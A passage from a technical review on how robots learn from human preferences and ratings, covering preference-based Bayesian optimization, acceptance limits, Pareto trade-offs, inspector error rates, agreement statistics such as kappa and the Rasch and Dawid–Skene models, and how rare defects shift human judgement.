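where f̂ is the estimated cost, ΔF̂ is the range of that cost over past trials, and z is larger in unexplored regions. The δ's are constants that the engineer chooses. If δ_G is 1, a setting with a 70% chance of being infeasible gets a penalty equal to 70% of the gap between the best and worst trials so far. Weights have therefore come back, but they only affect which settings the machine tries. An attempt that the person calls infeasible can't be the final choice, however good it looks. Zhu and colleagues report near-optimal results within a few trials on numerical benchmarks and on a simulated driving controller.

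Menn and colleagues used real machines to test a simpler version in which the user compares attempts and reports the ones that fail. Each method had 20 trials on a motor-driven pendulum that has to swing itself upright. The table shows the number of failed swings.

| Pendulum | Comparisons and failure reports | Comparisons only | Random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| With 5 g added | 6 | 8 | 12 |

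The differences are small enough to be due to chance, though they agree with the results of the much larger simulated tests. Fewer failures can also save time. In the drone experiment, a crashed flip took a median of 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a successful one.

A person who reports failures can also treat a preference as a limit. A user steering a one-wheeled robot over a ramp reported three attempts as crashes, and in all three the robot had turned too slowly. Menn and colleagues allow this deliberately, but such a limit can change whenever the user's opinion does, and an engineer can't check it against a measurement.

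Menn and colleagues' method uses failure reports but doesn't guarantee safety, since it learns which settings fail partly by trying them. "Safe" Bayesian optimization tries to keep every trial within the limits. In their simulations, it had few failures when its statistical assumptions were correct, but it explored so cautiously that it found no better settings than random search. On standard test functions, where the assumptions were wrong, it failed slightly more often than their method.

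*A human-centric framework for robotic task learning and optimization* (Roveda, Veerappan and colleagues, 2023) followed up the earlier sealing study in which an operator compared beads. The framework first used the operator's qualitative feedback to model what the operator knew about the task. A separate optimization program then used the model to get the best performance within the limits of the hardware and the task. *Active preference learning for velocity optimization of robotized sealing task* (Veerappan, 2021) had already combined a user's comparisons with limits on the arm's acceleration.

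Separate jobs are easiest to justify for hardware limits, because an operator's preference for quick turns doesn't change how strong a motor is. The two-step design could also save work when the hardware changes. A factory that bought a slower arm might rerun the second step without consulting the operator again, provided the operator's preferences were about the bead rather than how the old arm moved.

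### At the edge of a limit

Supporters of a combined score object that a limit is a weight in disguise. Suppose the best rating the robot can achieve rises steadily from 4.2 at an error of 0.3 mm to 4.8 at 0.7 mm. Relaxing the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 mm would gain 0.15 of a rating point. An engineer who refuses has in effect decided that a tenth of a millimetre is worth more than that. Mathematicians call this implied price the Lagrange multiplier:

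λ = dg*/dL

where g* is the best rating attainable within the limit L. Here λ is 1.5 points per millimetre. Inside the limit, on the other hand, width costs nothing. A bead with an error of 0.49 mm and a rating of 4.5 beats one with an error of 0.1 mm and a rating of 4.4.

The objection is right about limits chosen because they were round numbers, but it is weaker where something physical changes at the limit. If windows start to leak when the bead is more than 0.5 mm out, an extra tenth of a millimetre matters more at that point than elsewhere, and a fixed weight would misrepresent this. A limit also stays the same when other conditions change. If a new sealant made thick beads look even better, a robot with a fixed weight might start making leaky ones, which a limit would prevent.

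But the robot will tend to work right at the limit. The inspectors like thick beads, so the best passing bead is as thick as the limit allows, and any variation in the process then causes failures. If widths varied as much as they did on Piovarči and colleagues' printer, with a standard deviation of 0.175 mm, a robot aiming for beads 0.5 mm too wide would exceed the limit half the time. To keep 95% of the beads within it, the engineer can require

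μ + 1.645 s ≤ L

where μ is the average error and s its standard deviation. The robot then has to aim for beads no more than 0.21 mm too wide.

The scanner's random error can also let a bad bead pass. The table shows how often a bead would pass with one reading, with the mean of four readings, and with one reading against a stricter limit, assuming that the error of one reading has a standard deviation of 0.05 mm.

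| True width error | One reading, 0.50 mm limit | Mean of four, 0.50 mm limit | One reading, 0.42 mm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 mm | 98% | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 0.45 mm | 84% | 98% | 27% |
| 0.55 mm | 16% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.60 mm | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A 16% chance of a false pass might be tolerable for a single bead, but a learner gets many attempts. If it makes 20 beads with a true error of 0.55 mm, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. The inspectors will probably rate that bead highly for its thickness, so it becomes the best result so far and the learner makes more like it.

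The stricter limit prevents most false passes but also rejects a third of the beads that are only 0.40 mm out. Taking four readings prevents more false passes and rejects fewer of those beads if the reading errors are independent, though it wouldn't reveal a scanner that had slipped on its mount. A factory can save effort by rescanning only the current best bead. It should also make another bead with the same settings, because the process varies too. In the pendulum experiment, one of the starting settings failed in one run and succeeded in another.

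### Comparing lists of measurements

Limits don't settle what to do when several measured properties conflict among the attempts that pass. A slower nozzle might lay a more accurate bead but hold up the line. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, treat such conflicts as two separate things to learn. The learner has to solve

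maximize g(f(x))

where f(x) is the list of results that settings x produce, such as width error and laying time, and g is the value a person places on that list. Instruments supply the data on f, and the person's choices supply the data on g. The search works as follows:

1. The machine runs a batch of trials, and a Gaussian process learns to predict the results of other settings.
2. The person compares pairs of result lists. They can be hypothetical, but the most effective methods choose lists that the machine could plausibly achieve.
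3. A second Gaussian process learns g from the answers, using Thurstone's model of choice.
4. The optimizer picks the next batch by expected improvement in g(f(x)), allowing for the uncertainty in both models.
5. After the last batch, the person picks a favourite from all the results.

Suppose the person teaching the sealing robot prefers a bead that is 0.3 mm out and takes 40 seconds to one that is 0.1 mm out and takes 60. They then prefer the same 0.3 mm bead to one that is 0.5 mm out and takes 20 seconds. Both choices weigh 0.2 mm of accuracy against 20 seconds, so no fixed exchange rate explains both answers. The model can learn that accuracy becomes more valuable as the error grows. It can also learn that a material should be neither too stiff nor too flexible, which a weighted sum of stiffness and other properties can't express.

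People will answer only a limited number of questions, so the learner has to choose them well. Lin and colleagues use the same rule as in preferential Bayesian optimization, picking the pair of lists, y₁ and y₂, with the highest E[max(g(y₁), g(y₂))]. They prove that if the person never makes mistakes and the learner knows which results are achievable, this pair is also the best single question to ask before recommending a result. If the person's answers contain random error with standard deviation λ, the question falls short of the error-free ideal by at most 0.43λ.

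The simulated tests included problems in vehicle safety and car cabin design, with simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. With 75 comparisons, the method found better designs than either a search that compared finished designs directly or one that looked for good trade-offs without asking anyone. Asking all 75 questions in one session worked about as well as spreading them over three, so an engineer could answer everything after the first batch of trials and leave the machine to finish.

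However, comparing measurements can't reveal a quality that nobody measured. If two beads have the same width error and laying time, they get the same score, even if one is full of bubbles. Asking the person more questions wouldn't help, because they see only the numbers. The simulated people in the tests cared only about the measured results, so the tests couldn't show how much this matters. A factory could add the inspectors' mean rating of appearance to the list of results. The inspectors would then only have to judge appearance, and the person comparing lists would decide how much it matters.

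### Choosing from the best trade-offs

The remaining arrangement postpones the person's choice. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A result that no other result dominates is Pareto-optimal, and these results form the Pareto front. If the measures are width error and rating, beads A, B and C are all on the front, since each improvement in rating comes with a larger error. A bead with an error of 0.4 mm and a rating of 3.8 is not on the front, because B has a smaller error and a higher rating.

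If the robot couldn't make bead B, that fourth bead would join the front. No weighted sum could select this compromise over both A and C, but a person looking at all three could choose it. The front still includes bead C, so the factory still needs an acceptance limit or a person who knows about leaks.

The usual procedure is to find as much of the Pareto front as possible and then ask someone to choose from it. Ungredda, Marchi and colleagues (2021), in *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, point out that when trials are expensive, the search finds only a few results, and the person's favourite is unlikely to be among them. They let the person choose once, shortly before the search ends, from a predicted, continuous front. The remaining trials are then used to look for results closer to that choice.

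Fronts also grow quickly with the number of measures. If 100 beads varied independently on every measure, about 5 would be on the front with two measures, 14 with three and 28 with four. A person would find it hard to choose one of 28 beads by comparing four measures, and many of the trials that produced the other 27 would have been wasted on trade-offs the person didn't want.

Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, therefore search only the part of the front that the user seems to like. Their method starts in the same way as Lin and colleagues', by learning from comparisons and running a promising trial. It then looks for nearby settings that improve every measure at once. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the measures to reduce, and ∇fᵢ is the direction in which measure i rises fastest, the method finds the mixture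 of directions with the smallest length:

minimize ‖Σ αᵢ ∇fᵢ(x)‖² with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

The method then takes a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose nozzle speed is the only setting. If slowing down would reduce both the width error and the wasted sealant, the robot slows down. Once slowing down would reduce one but increase the other, some mixture of the two slopes is zero and the search stops. The α's are weights, but the method recalculates them at every step, and they don't express anyone's preferences.

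On six simulated problems, including car side impacts and ship design, this method got closer to the front and to the user's favourite than the same search without the extra steps. But the slopes aren't available from the machine, so the method has to estimate them from extra trials, up to 20 in every round. Roveda and colleagues' first sealing study used only 20 trials after its starting beads. A version that saved trials by using predicted slopes did about as badly as the search without the extra steps. The simulated users always preferred a dominating result, as the method assumes, but a real user might prefer a dominated one because of something that wasn't measured.

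### Separate ratings for separate qualities

Different ratings can also have separate jobs. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed raters videos of two attempts side by side and asked which was better, or whether they were equal, on each of several qualities. Asking only which attempt is better overall can make the choice hard. In one task, moving toast from a tray to a plate, one attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

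Raters wrote their own list of qualities for the toast task. For the other three tasks on a real robot arm, the researchers supplied the list:

- Laying a table involved the placement of each item, the formality of the setting, and care.
- Folding shorts involved the quality and wrinkles of each of three folds, and the final alignment.
- Putting a cube into one of three bowls involved which bowl the cube went into, along with speed and smoothness.

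A reward model learned to score a whole attempt τ on any quality l that it received as text. It used a logistic version of Thurstone's model:

P(attempt i better than j on quality l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(τᵢ, l) − r(τⱼ, l))))

In their main method, Torne and colleagues kept these scores separate. They trained the robot on recordings labelled with a score for each quality, so that it learned what a fast attempt or a hygienic one looks like. A user then requests a score for each quality, and the robot tries to produce an attempt that matches.

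The table shows success rates over 20 attempts per task. The robot trained on overall comparisons had about as many answers from raters as the one trained on separate qualities, except for the shorts, where it had fewer.

| Task | Imitation of demonstrations and successes | Overall comparisons | Separate qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laying a table | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Plating toast | 30% | 10% | 70% |
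| Folding shorts | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Cube into chosen bowl | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 37% | 34% | 75% |

The cube task favours separate qualities because it tests whether the robot can switch between bowls on request, which an overall score cannot represent. Without the cube task, the averages are 40%, 39% and 73%, so the advantage of separate qualities is still large. In a simulated task where the robot had to put two objects in boxes, the gap was much smaller (84% against 79%) and could be due to chance.

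Keeping the qualities separate also let a robot combine them in new ways. In another simulation, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on the left peg but only slowly on the right one. When the researchers asked for speed and the right peg together, the robot finished about a third faster than one trained on overall comparisons.

Torne and colleagues also tried averaging the separate scores into one number, and success on the two-object task fell from 84% to 18%. They changed the training method at the same time, which probably explains much of the drop, because the robot trained on overall comparisons also had only one number to learn from and reached 79%. The result is therefore not strong evidence against combining signals.

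The toast task partly addresses the problem of unmeasured qualities. Across 295 pairs of videos, raters used 41 labels, including hygiene, which an engineer choosing sensors might have overlooked. As the shorts-folding robot improved, raters shifted from judging whether it had made each fold to judging wrinkles and alignment. Collecting separate answers was also 1.85 times as fast as collecting overall ones, because a rater could give several after watching one pair of videos.

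Someone still has to decide which scores to request, which Torne and colleagues list as a limitation. If the robot can't be both very fast and very careful, the requested scores determine which quality suffers, much as weights would. But a user can change the requested scores without retraining the robot, whereas changing a reward weight usually requires retraining.

The experiment used no instruments to measure the qualities that people rated. Raters judged speed from video, although a clock would have been cheaper and more accurate. A factory could measure speed with a clock, have people rate hygiene, and keep the two scores separate, but Torne and colleagues didn't test this combination.

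## How reliable human ratings are and what calibration can repair

A robot that learns from human ratings also learns the raters' mistakes. Industrial inspection offers some of the best evidence of how common those mistakes are, because factories have long relied on people to find scratches, cracks and other flaws.

### What inspectors miss and what they wrongly reject

In most inspection tasks, people make the wrong decision 20% to 30% of the time, according to See, Drury and colleagues in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*. Misses are usually more common than false rejections. For machined products, *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that people catch 50% to 80% of defective items, and inspectors need considerable training to reach the top of that range.

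In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See tested 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry, who checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. They made these errors despite training. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides from partway through the study, describes training inspectors to 90% accuracy before they began. The slides' preliminary results show accuracy ranging from about 10% for some kinds of defect to 90% for others.

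False rejections do more harm as a learner improves. If half of a robot's early parts are defective, an inspector with these error rates rejects 425 defective parts and 175 good ones out of 1,000, so 71% of the rejections are correct. Once only 5% of the parts are defective, the inspector rejects about 43 defective parts and 333 good ones. Only 11% of those rejections are correct, so the robot is penalized mostly for good work.

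Telling inspectors to be more lenient would reduce false rejections but increase misses. Signal detection theory, whose use in industrial inspection Embrey (1976) reviewed, separates an inspector's strictness from their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell good parts from bad. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that the inspector's impression of each part has a Gaussian error and that the inspector rejects any part that seems worse than some threshold. Sensitivity is then

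d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of defective parts rejected, F is the share of good parts rejected, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. For See's inspectors, d′ is 1.036 − (−0.385) = 1.42. If they moved their threshold until they rejected only 10% of good parts, they would catch only 56% of defective ones. To improve on both counts, they would have to see the defects better.

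In See's study, a second inspector also checked the parts that the first had felt unsure about. This did little to improve overall accuracy, which suggests that inspectors were often confident when they were wrong. If so, an engineer can't rely on raters' confidence to decide which ratings to give less weight.

Inspectors can also differ widely. For the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), 12 airline inspectors spent two days on ten tasks, some on a real Boeing 737. One task was to find cracks spreading from beneath rivet heads. Eleven inspectors reached a 90% detection rate at crack lengths between 0.16 and 0.36 inches, but the twelfth reached it only at 0.91 inches. Inspectors who did well on one task didn't necessarily do well on another, so a factory should test its raters on the product they will rate. General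 aptitude tests are unlikely to help. In research on more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners, described by See and colleagues, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

For most of the airline inspectors, performance depended more on finding flaws than on judging them. This is useful because a factory can make flaws easier to find, for instance by magnifying each stretch of a sealant bead in turn.

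### Testing the raters

Factories test their raters with attribute agreement analysis, where an "attribute" is a judgement such as pass or fail, as opposed to a measured value. A typical test has four steps:

1. Experts choose a set of good, defective and borderline parts and agree on the right answer for each.
2. Several inspectors judge every part without seeing the answers or each other's decisions.
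3. They judge the same parts again later, in a new random order.
4. An analyst compares each inspector's two sets of decisions, then compares the inspectors with each other and with the experts' answers.

In *Assessment of Aircraft Engine Blade Inspection Performance Using Attribute Agreement Analysis*, 50 operators judged whether jet engine blades were fit for service. On average, an operator made the same decision twice for 82.5% of the blades and judged 67.7% correctly. All the operators agreed on only 15.4%, which partly reflects the size of the group. If 50 people each independently gave the usual answer 95% of the time, all of them would agree on only 8% of the blades.

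The gap between consistency and accuracy is more worrying. The average operator made the same wrong decision twice on 15% to 24% of the blades, depending on how the accuracy figure treats split decisions. Asking the same operator again wouldn't correct these errors. Someone who checked only for consistency would count them as good ratings.

The test also needs many defective parts. An inspector who catches 17 of 20 defects has a measured detection rate of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%.

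*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do multi-stage analysis, includes a sample report on circuit board inspectors who failed a reliability test. The report recommends agreeing on a pass mark before the next test and having experts settle disputed decisions until the inspectors meet it. It doesn't estimate the factory's defect rate or attribute defects to any machine, because the inspectors' decisions weren't reliable enough. The same caution makes sense when a machine learns from human ratings, because if the raters fail the test, an engineer can't tell whether a falling reward comes from worse work or from unreliable ratings.

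### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look impressive when nearly all the parts are good. As Quality Magazine points out, if 95% of parts are good, an inspector who passes everything will be right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives the formula as

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose two inspectors judge 100 parts, with these results:

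| | Second inspector passes | Second inspector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inspector passes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| First inspector rejects | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The two inspectors agree on 90 parts, so pₒ is 0.90. If each passed 93% of parts at random, they would both pass 86.5% and both reject 0.5%, so pₑ is 0.87. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. It is low because when one inspector rejects a part, the other also rejects it only two times in seven.

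Kappa depends heavily on the mix of parts. If the inspectors had both passed 45 parts, both rejected 45 and split on 10, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. A variant, PABAK, sets chance agreement at one half for pass-or-fail decisions and gives 0.80 in both cases. *Evaluating remote post-mortem veterinary meat inspections on pig carcasses using pre-recorded video* used PABAK and found very good agreement between two ways of inspecting carcasses. According to the paper, this may not mean much for rare findings, since most of the agreement comes from carcasses with nothing wrong. The table of counts is more informative than either kappa or PABAK.

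Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. For *PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), eight trained warehouse workers graded used smartphones. Kappa was 0.94 for storage capacity, which they could read from a screenshot, and 0.81 for the severity of cosmetic damage. Someone had to settle disagreements on about 7.4% of the items that two people labelled, mostly over borderline damage or missing side views. A factory that asks for one overall rating can't tell which part of the judgement is unreliable.

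Ratings with a low kappa can still be useful for training. If the errors are random, they largely cancel out over many ratings, though the learner needs more ratings as a result. Raters can also be wrong even when their kappa is high. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, in which annotators agree closely about which students are engaged, yet a system trained on their labels misses students who engage quietly.

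### Instructions, training and reference samples

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists unclear guidelines as one cause of inconsistent labels, because annotators fill the gaps with their own interpretations. The sample report in *DMAIC-Bench* recommends replacing vague wording with precise definitions and marked-up borderline examples, then training every inspector on them. For the sealant robot, a photograph of the worst smear that still deserves a 4 would probably help more than the phrase "minor blemishes only".

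*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) concluded that a majority vote among non-experts couldn't replace expertise. In an early trial, several non-experts marked defects in images of civil infrastructure, and their recognition quality was only 25%. By the usual definition, this means that if two people each marked 100 defects, only 25 of the marks would match. Matching outlines overlapped by 68%. The annotators mainly disagreed about whether a defect was there at all. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) describes a milder problem among experts, who may agree on where a defect is but draw its edge differently.

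Reference samples work only if whoever chose them was right and new products have similar faults. A learner may produce faults that no sample shows, such as a bead with a neat surface and a hollow core. Training can also spread a bias. If the sample bead for a 5 is too thick, every inspector will learn to favour thick beads. Kappa will rise, and the factory may conclude that the training worked.

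### Correcting for strict raters

Even well-trained inspectors differ in strictness. If a strict inspector rates Monday's beads and a lenient one rates Tuesday's, the robot will seem to have improved overnight. The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers developed for situations such as exams with several markers, estimates the quality of each item and the severity of each rater together. It assumes that

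ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

where Pₖ is the chance that rater j gives item i the score k, θᵢ is the item's quality, αⱼ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to get a k instead of the score below. In the pass-or-fail version with τ set to zero, a bead with a quality of 1 has an 88% chance of passing a lenient inspector with a severity of −1. With a strict inspector whose severity is 1, its chance is 50%. Analysts fit the model in the same way as Thurstone's.

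The inspectors have to rate some of the same beads, or at least share beads with a third inspector. Otherwise, the model can't separate an inspector's strictness from the quality of the batch. The model also treats each inspector as equally strict about every kind of defect. If an inspector is harsh about smears but forgiving about bubbles, a single correction will make their ratings too generous for bubbly beads and leave them too harsh for smeared ones.

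Severity is also only relative, because adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Analysts therefore usually set the average severity to zero, which makes the panel's average the standard by definition. If the whole panel overrates thick beads, the model overestimates their quality too.

*CleanPatrick* (2025) used a related model to mark errors in a collection of medical images. Three experts also checked 400 of the images. Their agreement on which images had wrong labels was only 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, where 0.667 is a common minimum. Yet leaving out any one expert changed few of the panel's combined judgments. This is some evidence that a panel can be more stable than its members, but the comparison exaggerates the panel's stability because both experts on each smaller panel were also on the full one.

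### Estimating errors without the right answers

The Rasch model corrects for strictness, but it treats a careless rater much like a careful one. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each rater's misses and false rejections even when nobody knows the right answers:

1. Take the majority decision on each part as a provisional answer.
2. Use these answers to estimate how often each inspector rejects defective and good parts, and what share of all parts are defective.
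3. Use these estimates to recalculate the chance that each part is defective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the new chances in place of the provisional answers, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that 10% of parts are defective, and three inspectors judge a new part as follows:

| Inspector | Rejects defective parts | Rejects good parts | Decision on this part | Likelihood ratio |
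|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 35% | reject | 0.85 / 0.35 = 2.43 |
| Second | 70% | 10% | reject | 0.70 / 0.10 = 7.00 |
| Third | 80% | 5% | pass | 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the decision would be for a defective part as for a good one. The odds of a defect start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the three ratios gives about 0.4 to 1. A majority vote would have rejected the part, although the chance that it is defective is only 28%.

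The method needs at least three inspectors. Decisions from two inspectors give only three independent proportions, which are too few to estimate five unknowns (two rates for each inspector and the share of defective parts). A third inspector brings both counts to seven. The method also assumes that inspectors are better than chance on the whole and make their mistakes independently.

The last assumption is the weakest, because some defects are hard for everyone to see. Suppose 10 of 100 beads have an obvious smear and another 10 have bubbles under the surface. Every inspector rejects the smeared beads and passes the rest. Their kappa is 1, the Rasch model finds no difference in severity, and Dawid and Skene's method estimates that nobody misses anything. In fact, every inspector has missed half the defective beads. The factory can discover this only with evidence from outside the panel, for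 example by cutting some beads open.

### People who rate robots

People who rate robots often have much less training than factory inspectors. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated arm moved a can from one table to another. Some struggled to decide what mattered. One first thought it essential that the arm not knock the can over, then changed their mind after seeing it pick up a fallen can. Another missed a small collision between the can and the table.

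Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling tool that marks moments such as collisions and shows how each attempt's most unusual measured feature compares with the average. It also chooses the order of the pairs and gives raters feedback on their consistency. They gave the tool to 21 people and a plain video interface to another 21. Each person compared 105 pairs, 10 of which were repeated at intervals during the session. People gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated pairs with the tool and 79% without it. If each answer was a choice between two options with the same chance of a slip every time, the tool cut slips from about 12% of answers to 6%. People using the tool also took 39% longer.

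The two groups were about equally confident in their answers and about equally worried that they had overlooked something. This fits See's finding that confidence is a poor guide. Lyu and colleagues introduced the tool's features together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

The tool could also make ratings less useful as a check on the instruments. It draws every rater's attention to the features that its designers chose to measure, so raters may become more consistent by relying on the same measurements. An engineer who wants ratings to reveal what the sensors miss could collect some ratings before showing raters any readings.

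The format of the question matters too. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues had 30 people teach a humanoid robot to swing a ball on a string into a cup. Some gave each attempt one to five stars, while the others chose the better of two attempts. To check whether the results were due to the learning algorithms, the researchers repeated the experiment with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup.

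| Feedback | Average attempt of first catch | Attempts that were catches |
|---|---|---|
| People, stars | 36 | 18% |
| People, comparisons | 19 | 30% |
| Cameras, distances | 24 | 25% |
| Cameras, comparisons | 28 | 19% |

When people gave the ratings, comparisons worked better than scores on both measures. When cameras did, the algorithm that used distances got more catches, and the difference in first catches could easily be due to chance. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that the people were better at comparing than at scoring. That is probably right, but some of the disadvantage of scoring may come from the coarse scale, since people had only five stars while the cameras measured exact distances.

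A comparison has an advantage that the Rasch model makes clear. When one rater judges two attempts, the same severity applies to both and cancels out:

(θ₁ − α) − (θ₂ − α) = θ₁ − θ₂

A strict rater and a lenient one should therefore choose the same attempt, apart from random error. The same cancellation protects comparisons when a rater becomes stricter over time, as several star raters did after the first catch. It doesn't remove a preference for thick beads, because that preference favours one bead over the other. Participants also reported in questionnaires that comparisons were no more pleasant to give.

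Two of the star raters said they had given the robot better ratings to motivate it. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reported similar behaviour among 18 people who taught a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people sent more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was behaving correctly.

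People also used rewards to tell the robot what to do next. They could attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf, apparently hoping that the robot would pick it up. The algorithm treated this as praise for whatever the robot had just done. As training went on, people sent more rewards per action, perhaps because they could see that the robot was learning from them.

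If someone is always too generous by the same amount, subtracting their average rating can correct the bias. Adjusting for severity can't repair a reward that refers to a future action, because the learner treats it as meaning something else. The designer has to change the interface, for example by adding a separate button for suggestions. Even so, all but one of the 18 people taught the robot the task, so the misunderstanding at most slowed learning.

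### Errors and differences in taste

When two people rate the same bead differently, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may like different things. Asking them both again shows whether the difference is stable. If they still disagree about whether a bead contains a bubble, at least one of them is wrong, but a stable disagreement about which bead looks better can be a matter of taste.

Neither kappa nor Dawid and Skene's method makes this distinction. If two inspectors like thick beads and a third likes thin ones, the method will assign the third a high error rate and give their ratings little weight. Averaging can also favour a bead that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half of a car maker's customers rate thick beads 5 and thin ones 2, and the other half do the reverse. Thick and thin beads would both average 3.5, so a medium bead that everyone rates 3.6 would win.

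*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting people into a few groups by taste and learning a separate reward for each group. A reward for every individual would need more ratings than most people will give and would be hard to check. The paper's example is a medical exoskeleton, a wearable robot that US regulators require companies to validate and evaluate clinically. The company chooses the number of groups. The method then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward best explains their "good" and "bad" labels, and retraining each group's reward mainly on its members' labels.

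The chance that person i belongs to group k is

γᵢₖ = ρₖLᵢₖ / (ρ₁Lᵢ₁ + ρ₂Lᵢ₂ + …)

where ρₖ is the chance of belonging to group k before seeing any labels, and Lᵢₖ is the probability of the person's labels under that group's reward. Suppose a customer labels four beads, and there are two groups of equal size. If the first group's reward gives each label a probability of 0.8, L is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. If the second group's reward gives each a probability of 0.4, L is 0.03. The customer then has a 94% chance of belonging to the first group. Labels from people outside a group also count a little in its training, so that a reward with few members doesn't overfit.

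In the tests, 30 simulated users each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of simulated walking and running robots. With three or five groups and no errors in the labels, the users were more satisfied on average than with a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user. The least satisfied 30% were better off too. The pattern largely held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

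But these users' tastes were fixed weights on three qualities, including stability and energy efficiency, and their errors came from a separate process. Real raters' labels mix taste and error. Someone who never notices small collisions will give the same labels as someone who doesn't mind them, so the method would group them together. Asking raters whether the can hit the table, as well as which attempt they prefer, would help separate taste from error.

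## How ratings and measurements drift over time

An inspector who passed a calibration test in January may rate the same bead differently in June. This is a problem for a learner that compares attempts made months apart. It matters little within a single batch, because inspectors judge all the parts by roughly the same standard. Suppose the sealant robot makes a bead in January that the inspectors rate 4.2. In June it makes a better one, but the inspectors have become stricter and rate it 4.0. The optimizer would treat the January settings as better and go back to them.

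The inspectors also see fewer defects as the robot improves. Half of its early beads might have smears, but only one in fifty might after some training. If the inspectors judge each bead partly against others they have seen recently, the robot's progress will shift their standard. They might overlook the rare remaining smear, or start objecting to marks they once ignored. Experiments have found both effects.

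### When defects become rare

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). If inspectors missed defects at the same rates, a defective bead's chance of being penalized would fall from 93% to 70% as defects fell from half of all beads to 1%, and the robot would gain about a quarter less from removing its last defects.

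Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of how people respond to rare and more common targets, drawn from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because the largest shifts came from the smaller studies and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

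How often raters miss a defect depends on how rare that kind of defect is, as well as on the overall defect rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

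Radiologists have missed more cancers when cancer was rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening over nine months. With these added, about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12%. They knew this session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

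*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses were slips of the hand. Of their 20 participants, those who could correct their previous answer missed 10% of the rare targets, against 31% for the others. But the participants answered in under three seconds, so the option to correct an answer would probably help less with an inspector who studies each bead. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to lapses of attention instead.

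Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite shift. In their first experiment, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

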